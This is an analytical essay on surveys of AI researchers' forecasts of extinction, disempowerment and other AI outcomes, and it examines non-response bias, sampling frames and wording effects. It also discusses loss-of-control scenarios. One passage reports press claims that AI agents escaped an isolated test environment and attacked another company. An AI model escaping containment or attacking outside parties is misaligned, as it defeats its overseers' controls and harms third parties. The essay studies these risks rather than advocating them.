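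What researchers expect after HLMI may matter more than when they expect it. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 60% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, up from 50% in 2016. The AGI attendees surveyed in 2012 gave a similar prospect a 90% chance, and the most-cited researchers gave it 50%. Published researchers resembled the most-cited group in how likely they thought vastly superhuman AI and an extremely bad outcome were. This fits the suggestion that people who think such AI is more likely also give more weight to extreme outcomes, although the 2023 survey adds only one group to the four from 2012 and 2013.

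The same researchers gave a median 80% chance that global technological progress would be dramatically faster 30 years after HLMI. Yet their median probability of an extremely good outcome was 10%, even though the form's example was "rapid growth in human flourishing". Many respondents evidently didn't think much faster technological progress would be enough to make the outcome extremely good. They may have doubted that people would share the gains, or they may have reserved the top category for something close to utopia.

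### The December 2024 round

The most recent round took place in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up their expectations as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". (It also calls the survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, although the 2023 round had 2,778 respondents.)

Press coverage, including SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, has concentrated on the separate question about extinction or disempowerment. Those answers can't fill the gap in the table, because the two questions gave very different means in the same survey. In 2023 the mean was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, against 9% for "extremely bad" on the outcome question. For the same reason, the rise in the median answer on extinction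 from 5% to 10% doesn't establish that answers to the outcome question also became more pessimistic.

Portfolio reports that the 2024 respondents did expect HLMI sooner, with the date for a 50% chance moving another five years earlier, to 2042. 34% would have felt most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progressed faster over the next five years, 34% if it progressed more slowly and 29% if it continued at its current speed.

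In the more detailed answers from 2023, four in five respondents chose one of the three middle options: 30% preferred somewhat slower progress, 27% the current speed and 23% somewhat faster progress. Only 5% chose "much slower" and 16% "much faster". These answers don't support reading the earlier figures as a split into two camps. Support for much slower progress had risen to 9% by 2024.

Support for safety research grew more steadily. The share who wanted society to give it a higher priority was 49% in 2016, 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. Most of the increase came between 2016 and 2022. Over the same period, the median for "extremely bad" did not change and the median for "extremely good" halved. Researchers seem to have become more interested in preventing harm without the typical researcher coming to think catastrophe more likely.

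These answers all predate the events that dominated discussion of AI risk in 2026. SMARTmania reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment that July and attacked the company Hugging Face, and that in September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development. The 2024 respondents had answered about a year and a half earlier, so their forecasts are a poor guide to what they would say now.

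SMARTmania also covers interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research with twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at roughly one in two. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more and considered that absurdly high. Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and safety teams were overrepresented, so the interviews can't show what employees of these companies think in general. But Nanda's lower limit is the same as the median answer from published researchers in the 2024 survey, though the survey question also counted disempowerment.

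### Harms short of extinction

Many of the harms that researchers worry about most would fit in the "on balance bad" category, between the neutral category and the catastrophic one. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The highest share, 86%, thought substantial or extreme concern was justified about AI making it easy to spread false information. The share was 79% for the manipulation of public opinion, 73% for authoritarian control of populations and 71% for worsening economic inequality. It was also 73% for AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses, which could be catastrophic.

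The concerns ranked in much the same order in 2024. Portfolio reports that 83% of respondents thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% thought the same of the manipulation of public opinion. The share was 46% for a powerful AI with wrongly set goals and 43% for an AI that causes a catastrophe.

These answers don't mean that researchers think inequality is a bigger danger than extinction. Grace and colleagues point out that a scenario may deserve concern because it is likely, disastrous, or both. Someone who thinks misinformation is almost certain and extinction has a 5% chance could be extremely concerned about both. But a researcher whose main worries are manipulation and surveillance has a good reason to give "on balance bad" a substantial probability, which makes a dip between neutral and extremely bad less likely.

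Of the 671 respondents asked in 2023, 55% attributed concerns about future AI risks almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research, compared with 59% in 2022. A researcher can consider most public fears confused and still give extinction a 5% or 10% chance.

### Surveys with other questions

Other surveys of researchers show a similar mix of general optimism and serious worry, but their questions make it much harder to see any one person's forecast.

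In 2022 Michael and colleagues surveyed people who had published at conferences on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. Grace and colleagues report that 36% of the 327 participants agreed, and 64% disagreed, that decisions by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war".

That looks more reassuring than the ESPAI round of the same summer, in which 48% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. But the linguistics question covered only decisions made by AI systems, which seems to leave out a person who uses AI to build a weapon. It also had a deadline of 2100 and wasn't conditional on HLMI. On the other hand, it included some outcomes less severe than human extinction, such as a nuclear war that most of humanity survived. "Plausible" also has no fixed probability. One researcher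 might call a 2% risk plausible and another might use the word only for risks above 20%, so they could give opposite answers while agreeing about the odds.

The Cybernews poll of October 2026 used similar language about a more specific danger, an AI system able to improve itself. Playtech reports that 30.4% of the poll's 103 researchers found it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible. These results don't necessarily show a steep rise in alarm from the 36% in 2022, because a "major risk" is a much weaker claim than a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war, and the "somewhat plausible" option gives people with mild worries something to agree with.

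In 2023, the polling organisation The Generation Lab asked 216 computer science professors how they felt about where "we will land with AI in the end". Grace and colleagues report that 20% were extremely optimistic, 52% somewhat optimistic, 15% somewhat pessimistic and 2% extremely pessimistic. In total, 72% were optimistic, close to the 68% of net optimists in the 2023 ESPAI.

The two surveys seem to disagree only about the worst case. Hardly any professors were extremely pessimistic, but 38% of the ESPAI respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The difference in format is enough to explain this. A professor who assigned probabilities of 25/40/15/10/10 to the five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad, would see a 65% chance of a good result and naturally choose "somewhat optimistic". That answer would not show the 10% chance of something like extinction.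 If every professor held that view, the poll would have shown complete agreement on mild optimism.

The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey has the same limitation. Portfolio reports that 56% of the AI experts surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of American adults. This is good evidence that experts are more hopeful than the public about the next two decades, but it is little evidence about the long-run effects of HLMI, which many of those experts may not expect by then.

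In a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers who could name their main concern in their own words, only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. The question measured which concern comes first, so a researcher who thinks extinction has a 5% chance could easily name misinformation because it is already doing damage. Portfolio makes much the same point, and adds that the study doesn't refute the ESPAI figures because it used a different sample and method. ESPAI's wording may still explain some of the difference, since a form that lists human extinction obliges everyone to consider it and could prompt a worry they'd otherwise ignore.

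## Who was asked and who answered

About 85% of the researchers invited to the 2023 ESPAI didn't take part, and the 2011 Oxford poll surveyed only attendees of a single conference. Anyone who treats these answers as the opinion of experts in general has to assume something about how experts who weren't asked or didn't reply would have answered.

A sample can mislead because its sampling frame leaves out some experts, because people choose whether to attend a meeting or answer a survey, or because there are so few answers that chance can skew the result. Collecting more answers reduces chance error but doesn't fix a bad frame or self-selection.

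### Frames, self-selection and chance

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's invitees are drawn. For the 2011 poll, it was in effect the guest list of one conference. Even if every guest had responded, the poll would not have covered AI researchers who had no interest in attending.

Self-selection, in which people decide for themselves whether to take part, can bias a poll if that decision is related to their opinions. It could have affected the Oxford poll twice, first when people chose to attend a conference on machine intelligence, and again when about six in ten of those who could have answered did not hand in a form.

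Chance error remains even in a perfectly random draw from a complete list. If a share p of all experts holds some view and n of them answer, about 95% of random samples will give a share within this margin of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that "many" of the 35 respondents gave strong weight to both extremes, but they didn't give a number. Suppose it was 18, or 51%. Even if the 35 had been a random draw from all the world's experts, the margin of error would be about 17 percentage points either way, so the true share could easily have been anything from 35% to 68%. The groups of visitors with similar views made the estimate less certain. If the 35 forms carried only as much information as 20 independent ones, the margin would be 22 points.

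Quadrupling the number of answers halves the margin of error, so 140 answers would have reduced it to about 8 points. But if people who expect AGI to be harmless tend not to attend conferences about it, polling ten more such conferences would make the estimate more precise without correcting its bias.

### What the missing 85% could change

For the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They found email addresses for 20,066 of them, but 1,607 addresses failed. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) took part.

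Among those who answered the outcome question, 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. What share of everyone invited would have said so? The survey can't answer that, but simple arithmetic sets limits:

- If none of the 15,681 non-respondents would have said so, the share among all invited is 0.15 × 38%, or about 6%.
- If all of them would have, it is about 91%.
- If non-respondents are half as likely as respondents to say so (19%), it is 0.15 × 38% + 0.85 × 19%, or about 22%.

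These are calculations from assumptions, not findings. In general, the error from non-response equals the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the difference in opinion between respondents and non-respondents. If 85% didn't respond, the published result is off by 85% of any such difference.

The limits of 6% and 91% are far apart because they allow for absurd cases. It's more useful to ask how different non-respondents would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The overall share would fall below 10% only if about one non-respondent in 20 or fewer gave extremely bad outcomes a 10% chance. Respondents would then be more than seven times as likely to do so, which is hard to believe when the invitation was vague and respondents were paid. It's therefore fairly safe to say that a substantial minority of published researchers took the risk seriously in 2023. The exact figure of 38%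 is much less certain, because non-respondents could have been half as likely to give that answer.

The median is sensitive to who responded. It was 5% because almost 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. For the median of everyone invited to be at least 5%, about 49% of non-respondents would have to agree. If their share were just over nine points lower than the respondents' share, the overall median would fall below 5%. It might only fall to 3% or 4%, but it would no longer be true that the typical researcher sees at least a 5% chance.

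The same arithmetic applies to the conference polls. The last column of this table assumes that half the respondents hold a given view and that non-respondents could hold any view.

| Poll | People who took part | Response rate | Chance error, either way | Possible share among all invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | about 41% | 17 points | 21% to 79% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | 65% | 12 points | 32% to 68% |
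| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2 points | 8% to 92% |

The ESPAI has by far the smallest chance error but the widest range for non-response. The AGI conference poll has the narrowest range for non-response, but it covers only people who went to two linked conferences in Oxford, so we can't learn much about the field from it despite its high response rate. The ESPAI sampled a broader group, but its response rate was low, so its results are informative about the field only if those who answered were reasonably typical, which Grace and colleagues could partly check.

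### Attempts to reduce participation bias

People who care about a subject will often fill in a survey for nothing, so payment mostly helps to bring in those who don't care. In 2023 Grace and colleagues tested the effect of payment on two pilot groups, each made up of 5% of the email addresses. They offered one group $50 or an equivalent donation to charity, and the other nothing. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they then offered the money to everyone, including the unpaid group. They estimated that the survey took a median of 16 minutes. They also announced it in advance and sent at least four reminders.

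The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk, so people were less likely to accept or decline because of their views on extinction. Recipients could still have guessed that the survey covered risk, because the emails linked to earlier rounds and included some of the organisers' names and affiliations.

Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering any questions. They are the non-respondents most likely to have been put off by the content. But AI Impacts points out that they could see at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Even if all 492 had stayed and none had given an extremely bad outcome a 10% chance, the share of respondents who gave it that chance would have fallen only from 38% to about 32%.

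Of those who answered at least one question, 95% finished the survey, compared with 73% in the 2022 round. Nobody who reached the outcome question skipped it, probably because the form required an answer.

### Comparing respondents with non-respondents

Grace and colleagues also drew random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents and looked them up in public sources. They compared gender, region, the year in which people started a PhD, citations, and whether people worked in industry or academia. Some of this was guesswork, but the two samples clearly differed:

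- People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents.
- Women were 66% as common.
- People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person contacted.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average.

(In the January 2024 preprint the first two figures are also relative to the average person contacted. With a response rate of 15%, the choice of baseline changes them by only about four points.)

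Only about 18% of respondents worked in industry, compared with 30% of non-respondents. This gap matters less for the outcome question than its size suggests, because industry and academic respondents both gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 5%. For extremely good outcomes, the medians were 12.75% in industry and 10% in academia, so including more industry researchers might have made the results slightly more optimistic.

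Women made up only about a tenth of both respondents and non-respondents. They generally expected less extreme outcomes in both directions, so underrepresenting them would exaggerate the extremes. But even if women and men differed by 20 points on a question, correcting the balance would change the overall result by less than a point.

By contrast, AI Impacts concludes that correcting the share of respondents from Asia would probably make the results show more concern. Respondents who did their undergraduate degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the separate questions about extinction or disempowerment, compared with 5% for those from North America and Europe.

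Even if the citation gap means that busy senior researchers left the survey to their students, this hardly affected the results. An extremely bad outcome was given at least a 5% chance by 57.8% of all participants, 59% of those with at least 1,000 citations, and 56.3% of those with at least 10,000. Years in the field made slightly more difference. The share fell to 51.4% among people with at least ten years in their current field and 48% among those with at least twenty, so the median estimate in the twenty-year group was below 5%.

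All these checks can correct only for traits found in public data, which doesn't include opinions about AI risk. Two doctoral students of the same age, in the same city and with the same number of citations might disagree completely about the risk of extinction, but the comparison would treat them as interchangeable. If only the worried one responds, the sample will look balanced and still be biased. The demographic results make some sources of bias unlikely, such as a shortage of senior people, but they don't show whether worried people were more willing to take part.

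### The critics and AI Impacts' replies

In October 2025 AI Impacts responded to the main criticisms of the survey's methods. Critics had said that the response rate was low, that the survey might be biased to please its funders, and that people concerned about AI risk were more likely to take part, perhaps because they recognised the organisers.

On the response rate, AI Impacts replies that 15% is ordinary for this kind of survey. It cites a 2003 analysis of 199 online surveys, in which the median rate was 26% but surveys with more than 20,000 invitations could expect about 10%. It also cites a 2025 survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues, which was about half as large again and had a response rate of 4%. (Judging by its size, this is probably the study of more than 4,000 researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern.)

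This is good evidence that the ESPAI wasn't unusually careless, but it doesn't make the result more accurate, because a survey can have a typical response rate and a large bias. Where the two surveys seem to disagree, the one by O'Donovan and colleagues is a poor basis for correcting the ESPAI. 96% of the people it invited didn't respond, so it is even more exposed to non-response bias.

AI Impacts, the organiser, has links to the AI safety community, which works on preventing disasters from AI. Researchers who recognised the name might have responded because they were sympathetic, or deleted the email because they weren't. AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that this had much effect. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its warnings about AI. All the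 combinations had initial response rates of 8 or 9%. AI Impacts admits that this wasn't a careful experiment, because it was changing other parts of the invitation at the same time. Its point about 2016 is more persuasive, because AI Impacts was almost unknown then, but the response rate was somewhat higher and the median for extremely bad outcomes was already 5%.

AI Impacts accepts that safety researchers were probably more likely to take part, and says that some of them wrote in to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation. But it argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the form described as having a particular interest in the topic. Even if every one of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them all would lower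 the share of respondents who did so from 38% to about 31%.

That calculation covers committed safety researchers, but a milder form of the problem could involve more people. About 40% of the sample (1,113 respondents) said they had thought about the subject "a lot", meaning enough to have their own views, or "a great deal". Nobody knows whether the share is as high among non-respondents, but people with their own views on a subject seem more likely to want to share them.

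There is also some evidence that people refused because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts gave tens of thousands of non-respondents a link where they could explain why they had declined. Twelve used it, and two of those had declined because they feared that the results would help campaigns to slow AI down, or would draw attention away from systemic problems and towards long-term risks. People with either motive probably worry less than average about extinction, so refusals like these would make the results look somewhat too pessimistic. AI Impacts estimates that at most about 10% of non-respondents had such motives. If 10% of non-respondents in 2023 had stayed away because they dismissed the risk, and the rest resembled the respondents, the share for everyone invited would be about 35% instead of 38%.

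The objection about funders concerns the survey itself. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also fund work on AI risk, paid for the 2023 survey. Critics suspect that organisers who depend on such money have a reason to find that experts are worried. AI Impacts replies that money for this work has been easy to find, so it has little need to please anyone. It adds that much of the budget went to respondents, and that it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias only to introduce some for the funders' benefit.

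That reply covers only deliberate distortion, but funders can also influence research by choosing which projects to fund. A survey with a different funder might have asked more about medicine or wages and less about extinction. Still, the wording of the outcome question is public, Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance, and the anonymised answers are online. Anyone who suspects a slanted analysis can therefore redo it instead of relying on assurances about motives.

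AI Impacts also points out that respondents who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of extinction or disempowerment of 5%, the same as all respondents. People who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey because they feel strongly about it, so this is good evidence that enthusiasts didn't create the 5% median. It is weaker evidence about the mean or the number of very high answers, which a few highly motivated people could raise without moving the median.

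AI Impacts suggests that a future survey could pay some people much more than $50. If the higher payment brought in many more people and their answers were the same, that would be direct evidence against participation bias. If the answers changed, the difference would give some idea of the size of the bias.

### Are people who think more about AI more pessimistic?

The Oxford respondents had thought about machine intelligence far more than most people. If thinking more about the subject leads researchers to expect extreme outcomes, the two-peaked answers of 2011 could reflect better knowledge as well as a biased sample. The 2023 ESPAI is large enough to test for a link between prior thought and extreme expectations, but its published results on this contradict each other.

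Grace and colleagues compare people who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines with those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal". They report how many people in each group gave an extreme outcome more than a 10% chance, and in another table they report each group's median:

| | Little thought | Much thought |
|---|---|---|
| Share giving extremely good more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
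| Median for extremely good | 10% | 15% |
| Share giving extremely bad more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

These numbers can't all be right. If 71% of a group answered above 10%, the group's median must be above 10%, so it can't be 5%. Both results for extremely good outcomes are also impossible. With a median of 10%, at most half of the answers can be above 10%, so the share can't be 68%. With a median of 15%, at least half must be above 10%, so the share can't be 41%. Only the pair for extremely bad outcomes among people who had thought little is consistent.

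The shares are also inconsistent with the overall result. They imply that about 1,000 of the 621 people in the "little thought" group and 1,113 in the "much thought" group gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030 people, gave it a chance of 10% or more. Only about 3% of those who had given the subject a moderate amount of thought could then have answered 10% or more, which would make them far less worried than either of the other two groups.

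This suggests the error is in the shares, not the medians. The preprint has the same figures in both tables, so it doesn't show which are wrong. Until someone recounts the public data, it would be unwise to quote the 71%, or to conclude from the equal medians that prior thought makes no difference.

The separate questions about extinction or disempowerment offer better evidence. People who had thought a lot or a great deal gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little or very little. The difference is modest, and the two medians are much closer to each other than to the 25% median from the 2026 summit on existential risk.

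The reason for the difference is unclear. Grace and colleagues note that thinking about a subject should improve people's predictions, but people may also think about AI's impacts because they are already worried. Those who read a lot about these questions may also be influenced by what they read, since much of it is probably written by people who consider the danger serious. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and see whether their forecasts changed as they learned more.

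The Oxford poll provides little evidence on whether prior interest was related to respondents' answers. Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant correlation between prior interest and any of the outcomes. But they had so few forms and tested so many pairs of variables that a correlation weaker than about 0.55 wouldn't have counted as significant. Most respondents were also very interested, so there was little variation to compare.

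It is unclear how prior thought about AGI relates to expectations of extremely good outcomes. If people who have thought more give higher probabilities to both extremes, then thinking about AGI is associated with the two-peaked pattern of 2011. If they give a higher probability only to the bad extreme, they are more pessimistic. The two tables conflict on this, since people who had thought more appear more hopeful in the medians but less hopeful in the shares.

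### Who counts as an expert

A survey's results depend on who is on the list, even if everyone responds. The list for the 2023 ESPAI was everyone who had published at one of six venues in a single year. This rule is transparent and prevents the organisers from favouring people they agree with. But it also gives a student with one paper the same weight as the head of a major laboratory. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years.

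The rule leaves out researchers who publish elsewhere, engineers at AI companies who don't publish, and nearly all economists, historians and political scientists. Their absence matters because whether machines that outperform everyone would lead to shared wealth, dictatorship or war depends on institutions as well as technology. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting skill and knowledge of the non-technical factors.

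The Pew Research Center built the sample for its 2025 survey of AI experts from the lists of several conferences, whereas the Oxford poll questioned whoever was in the room at one meeting. With lists, researchers can choose conferences that cover different parts of the field, and they know whom they have missed. Their choice of conferences determines who counts as an expert. Adding meetings on law, business or ethics would bring in people who know more about AI's effects on society and less about how the systems work.

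Pew's finding that most experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States describes the kind of people on the lists Pew drew from. Even if Pew and ESPAI had asked the same question, their results could have differed because they surveyed different people. Such differences can be large. In the 2012 and 2013 surveys, AGI conference attendees gave an extremely bad outcome three times the average probability that the most-cited researchers gave it on the same form.

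The best sampling frame depends on the purpose. Published authors are a sensible group to ask about what machines might be able to do, but a list with more social scientists would be better for judging how governments and companies would respond. People who specialise in AI risk have studied the question most closely, but many of them chose that work because they were already worried. The five probabilities in the outcome question depend on all of these subjects, and no profession is expert in all of them.

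## Experiments on the wording of the question

Even a perfect sample of experts could give misleading answers if small changes in wording affect their answers. Comparing surveys can't show how much wording matters, because the surveys usually also differ in who took part. For example, Sandberg and Bostrom's form and the ESPAI form label the worst outcome differently, but conference guests filled in the first and published authors filled in the second.

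An experiment gets around this by taking one group of people and letting chance decide who sees which version. Suppose 2,000 researchers take a survey, and a computer picks half of them at random to see version A while the rest see version B. The halves will contain nearly the same mix of optimists, pessimists, students and professors, because nothing about a person affects which version they get. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference. When shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups with n₁ and n₂ members give some answer, the margin of error on the difference is about

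1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

Random assignment doesn't correct for people who never reply, since they are absent from both groups. A difference between the groups' answers is a framing effect only if both versions of the question describe the same thing. If one version adds a deadline, a sensible person should give a lower probability.

### Three versions of the extinction question

At the end of the 2023 ESPAI, each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. All three begin "What probability do you put on", name a cause, and continue "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". They differ in the cause and the deadline:

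| Version | Cause | Deadline | People who answered | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | "future AI advances" | none | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Loss of control | "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | none | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| 100-year | "future AI advances" | "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 41% |

A disaster within a century is also a disaster at some point, so the 100-year deadline should lower the answers or leave them unchanged. The results are consistent with this. The share answering 10% or more was six points lower than for the general version, with a margin of error of about five points. The small drop suggests either that most people who fear this kind of disaster expect it within a century, or that many of them paid little attention to the deadline.

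The median answer to the loss-of-control version was twice as high as the median answer to the general version. This is inconsistent if both groups hold the same views, as random assignment should roughly ensure. The general version covers extinction caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, but also other routes, such as people who stay in control of AI and use it to build a weapon that kills everyone. Anyone with consistent views must therefore give the loss-of-control version the same answer or a lower one.

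The doubled median makes the effect look bigger than it is. People favour round numbers, so a median can easily jump from 5% to 10%. It stays below 10% when 47% of answers are 10% or higher, and reaches 10% when 51% are. Those shares differ by only four points, and the margin of error is nearly five, so chance alone could explain the difference. But the medians were also 5% and 10% in 2022, when far fewer people answered. A coherent group would also have given lower answers to the narrower question, so even equal answers would suggest that the wording mattered. A real effect of wording therefore seems more likely than chance producing the same pattern twice.

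One explanation is that a named cause makes a disaster easier to picture. Psychologists use the term "conjunction fallacy" for rating a specific event as more probable than a general one that includes it. Another explanation is that some respondents assumed a loss of control and estimated how likely it would be to end in extinction. If so, they were answering a different question, and their answers weren't inconsistent. AI Impacts tests its questions on people who think aloud as they answer, and similar interviews could help to tell the two explanations apart.

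### Exactly 10%

Grace and colleagues describe the shares in the last column in two ways. In their text, 47%, 51% and 41% of respondents give a "greater than 10%" chance, but their chart of the same results is labelled "10% or higher". The difference matters because many people answer exactly 10%. If 30 people in a hundred answered exactly 10% and 21 answered higher, the share would be 51% by the chart's definition and 21% by the text's.

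In the loss-of-control version, 51% of people answered at least 10%, including some who answered exactly 10%. If 51% had answered more than 10%, the median would also be above 10%, but it is 10%. The paper's abstract also uses "at least".

(The paper's table on prior thought about AI's social impacts also uses "greater than 10%". Reading its shares as "at least 10%" would remove only one of the three contradictions between those shares and the medians.)

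### The 162 answers of 2022

The 2022 survey had 738 participants, but only 162 answered the loss-of-control version and 149 answered the general one. Critics objected to headlines that presented the results as the views of 738 researchers. In response to the charge that only a handful of people had answered questions about extinction, AI Impacts points out that it deliberately gives each version to a random subset, and that every respondent also receives the outcome question, which names extinction as an example.

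As critics say, a headline should give the number of people who answered the question it quotes. But 162 randomly chosen respondents are enough for a rough estimate. If half of them gave a particular answer, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way, which is small compared with the uncertainty about how people who never took the survey would have answered.

The outcome question only partly supports the headline figure, because it doesn't mention loss of control. But 48% of the 559 people who answered it in 2022 gave the worst category at least a 10% chance, so worry about something like extinction wasn't confined to the 162 people behind that figure. Better support came in 2023, when 661 people answered the loss-of-control question and the median was again 10%.

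### One question about extinction and one about everything

Respondents in 2023 gave lower probabilities on the outcome question than on the extinction questions. The mean was 9% for "extremely bad" and 16.2% for the general version of the extinction question.

This is odd, because the outcome question assumes that HLMI will exist and the extinction question doesn't. Suppose a respondent gives exactly those two means, thinks HLMI has an 80% chance of ever existing, and counts extinction and disempowerment as extremely bad. The worlds with HLMI then contribute at most 0.8 × 9%, or 7.2 points, to their 16.2%. The other 9 points have to come from the 20% of worlds without HLMI, so the respondent would have to think that weaker AI has a 45% chance of ending or disempowering humanity in those worlds, which few people can believe.

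Some respondents may not consider disempowerment extremely bad, in which case their answers are consistent. The format could also matter, because a person who writes 50% in a single box may write less when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes and see how little is left for the others. Order could matter too, because the outcome question came early in the survey and the extinction question came last, after other questions about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered in the same order and format, so random assignment can't separate these explanations.

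Grace and colleagues consider the answers to the four questions "mostly consistent". That is fair for broad claims, since on every question 38% to 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of something this bad, and a majority gave at least 5%. It isn't true of the averages, which differ by a factor of almost two.

### Unstable dates

Wording has had larger effects on forecasts of when AI will reach human level. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, and others about "full automation of labor", meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

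Since a job is made up of tasks, machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Full automation of labour should therefore be possible by the time HLMI exists, but the forecasts put it 69 years later. The gap was also more than 60 years in 2016 and 2022, so it isn't peculiar to one sample.

Some of the difference may have causes other than framing. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. People who were asked about occupations had also just estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they expected to be among the last that machines could do. The most common suggestions were in computing and mathematics, followed by the sciences, so many people seem to have been thinking of work like their own. Thinking about the hardest job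 to automate may well have led them to choose a later date for all occupations.

Comparing answer formats provides a cleaner test, because all respondents received the same definition of HLMI. Half received the probabilities 10%, 50% and 90% and gave the number of years until HLMI would be that likely. The other half received periods of 10, 20 and 40 years and gave the probability that HLMI would be feasible by then. Respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

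That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a change that attracted much more attention. The change over time is still real, because both rounds used both formats, and even the longer forecast of 34 years was shorter than the combined forecast of 37 years in 2022. Comparisons between years are therefore more reliable than any single date.

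The answers about extinction seem to change less with the wording than the dates do, but the test was also easier to pass. All three versions of the extinction question asked for a percentage, so the results don't show whether a different format would change the answers.

### Odds instead of percentages

Members of the public gave very different answers when the format did change. Karger and colleagues, who ran a large forecasting tournament in 2022, also surveyed 912 college graduates. The graduates' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 2%. In a follow-up survey, participants from the same sample saw ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then gave their own estimate of the risk as "1 in X".

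The median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, which is about 600,000 times lower. The new estimate is about a third of the probability that a given baby will grow up to be president. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

The follow-up changed both the examples and the answer format, so it can't show which had the larger effect. The examples encourage people to place extinction on a scale that runs down to 1 in 10 million. The "1 in X" format also makes tiny probabilities easy to write, while a percentage suggests a whole number between 0 and 100. Showing the same examples as percentages, or asking for "1 in X" with only common events as examples, would separate the two effects. It's also unclear which format's answers are closer to what people believe, since both formats could have distorted them.

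AI Impacts doubts that this effect undermines its results. Somebody who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would write 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they had also meant something minuscule. AI Impacts knows of no other study that found the effect. Grace and colleagues add that researchers may be less susceptible to it because of their knowledge of AI and quantitative training.

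The point about whole numbers is a good reply to the idea that people have a tiny probability in mind and round it badly. It's a weaker reply if people have no definite probability in mind until they're asked for one. They may think of extinction as "unlikely but possible" and then look for a number that fits, which could be 5% on one form and 1 in 100,000 on another.

The odds format could matter for expert forecasts even if it affected experts much less than the public. Hadshar reports that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a median of 3% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. If the odds format lowered that a hundredfold, a far smaller effect than it had on the public, the median would be about 1 in 3,300. Nobody appears to have tried the format on AI researchers. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better ways of eliciting low probabilities among five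 topics for the Forecasting Research Institute's future work.

### The labels on the outcome question

The labels on the five categories may also influence people's answers. "Human extinction" is a much more definite example than "rapid growth in human flourishing".

The extinction example could raise the probability people give to the worst category by reminding them of a possibility they would otherwise have ignored. It could also lower that probability by making the category seem narrower. Someone who fears a permanent dictatorship, for instance, might decide that it isn't as bad as extinction and put it under "on balance bad". The example for the best category is vaguer and gives people less to picture.

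AI Impacts acknowledges that it isn't clear what respondents mean by "extremely bad". Some mentioned risks other than extinction in their written comments, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about such risks. The word "extinction" may also suggest different causes from "disempowerment", so a headline about the "risk of extinction" could misrepresent what people meant.

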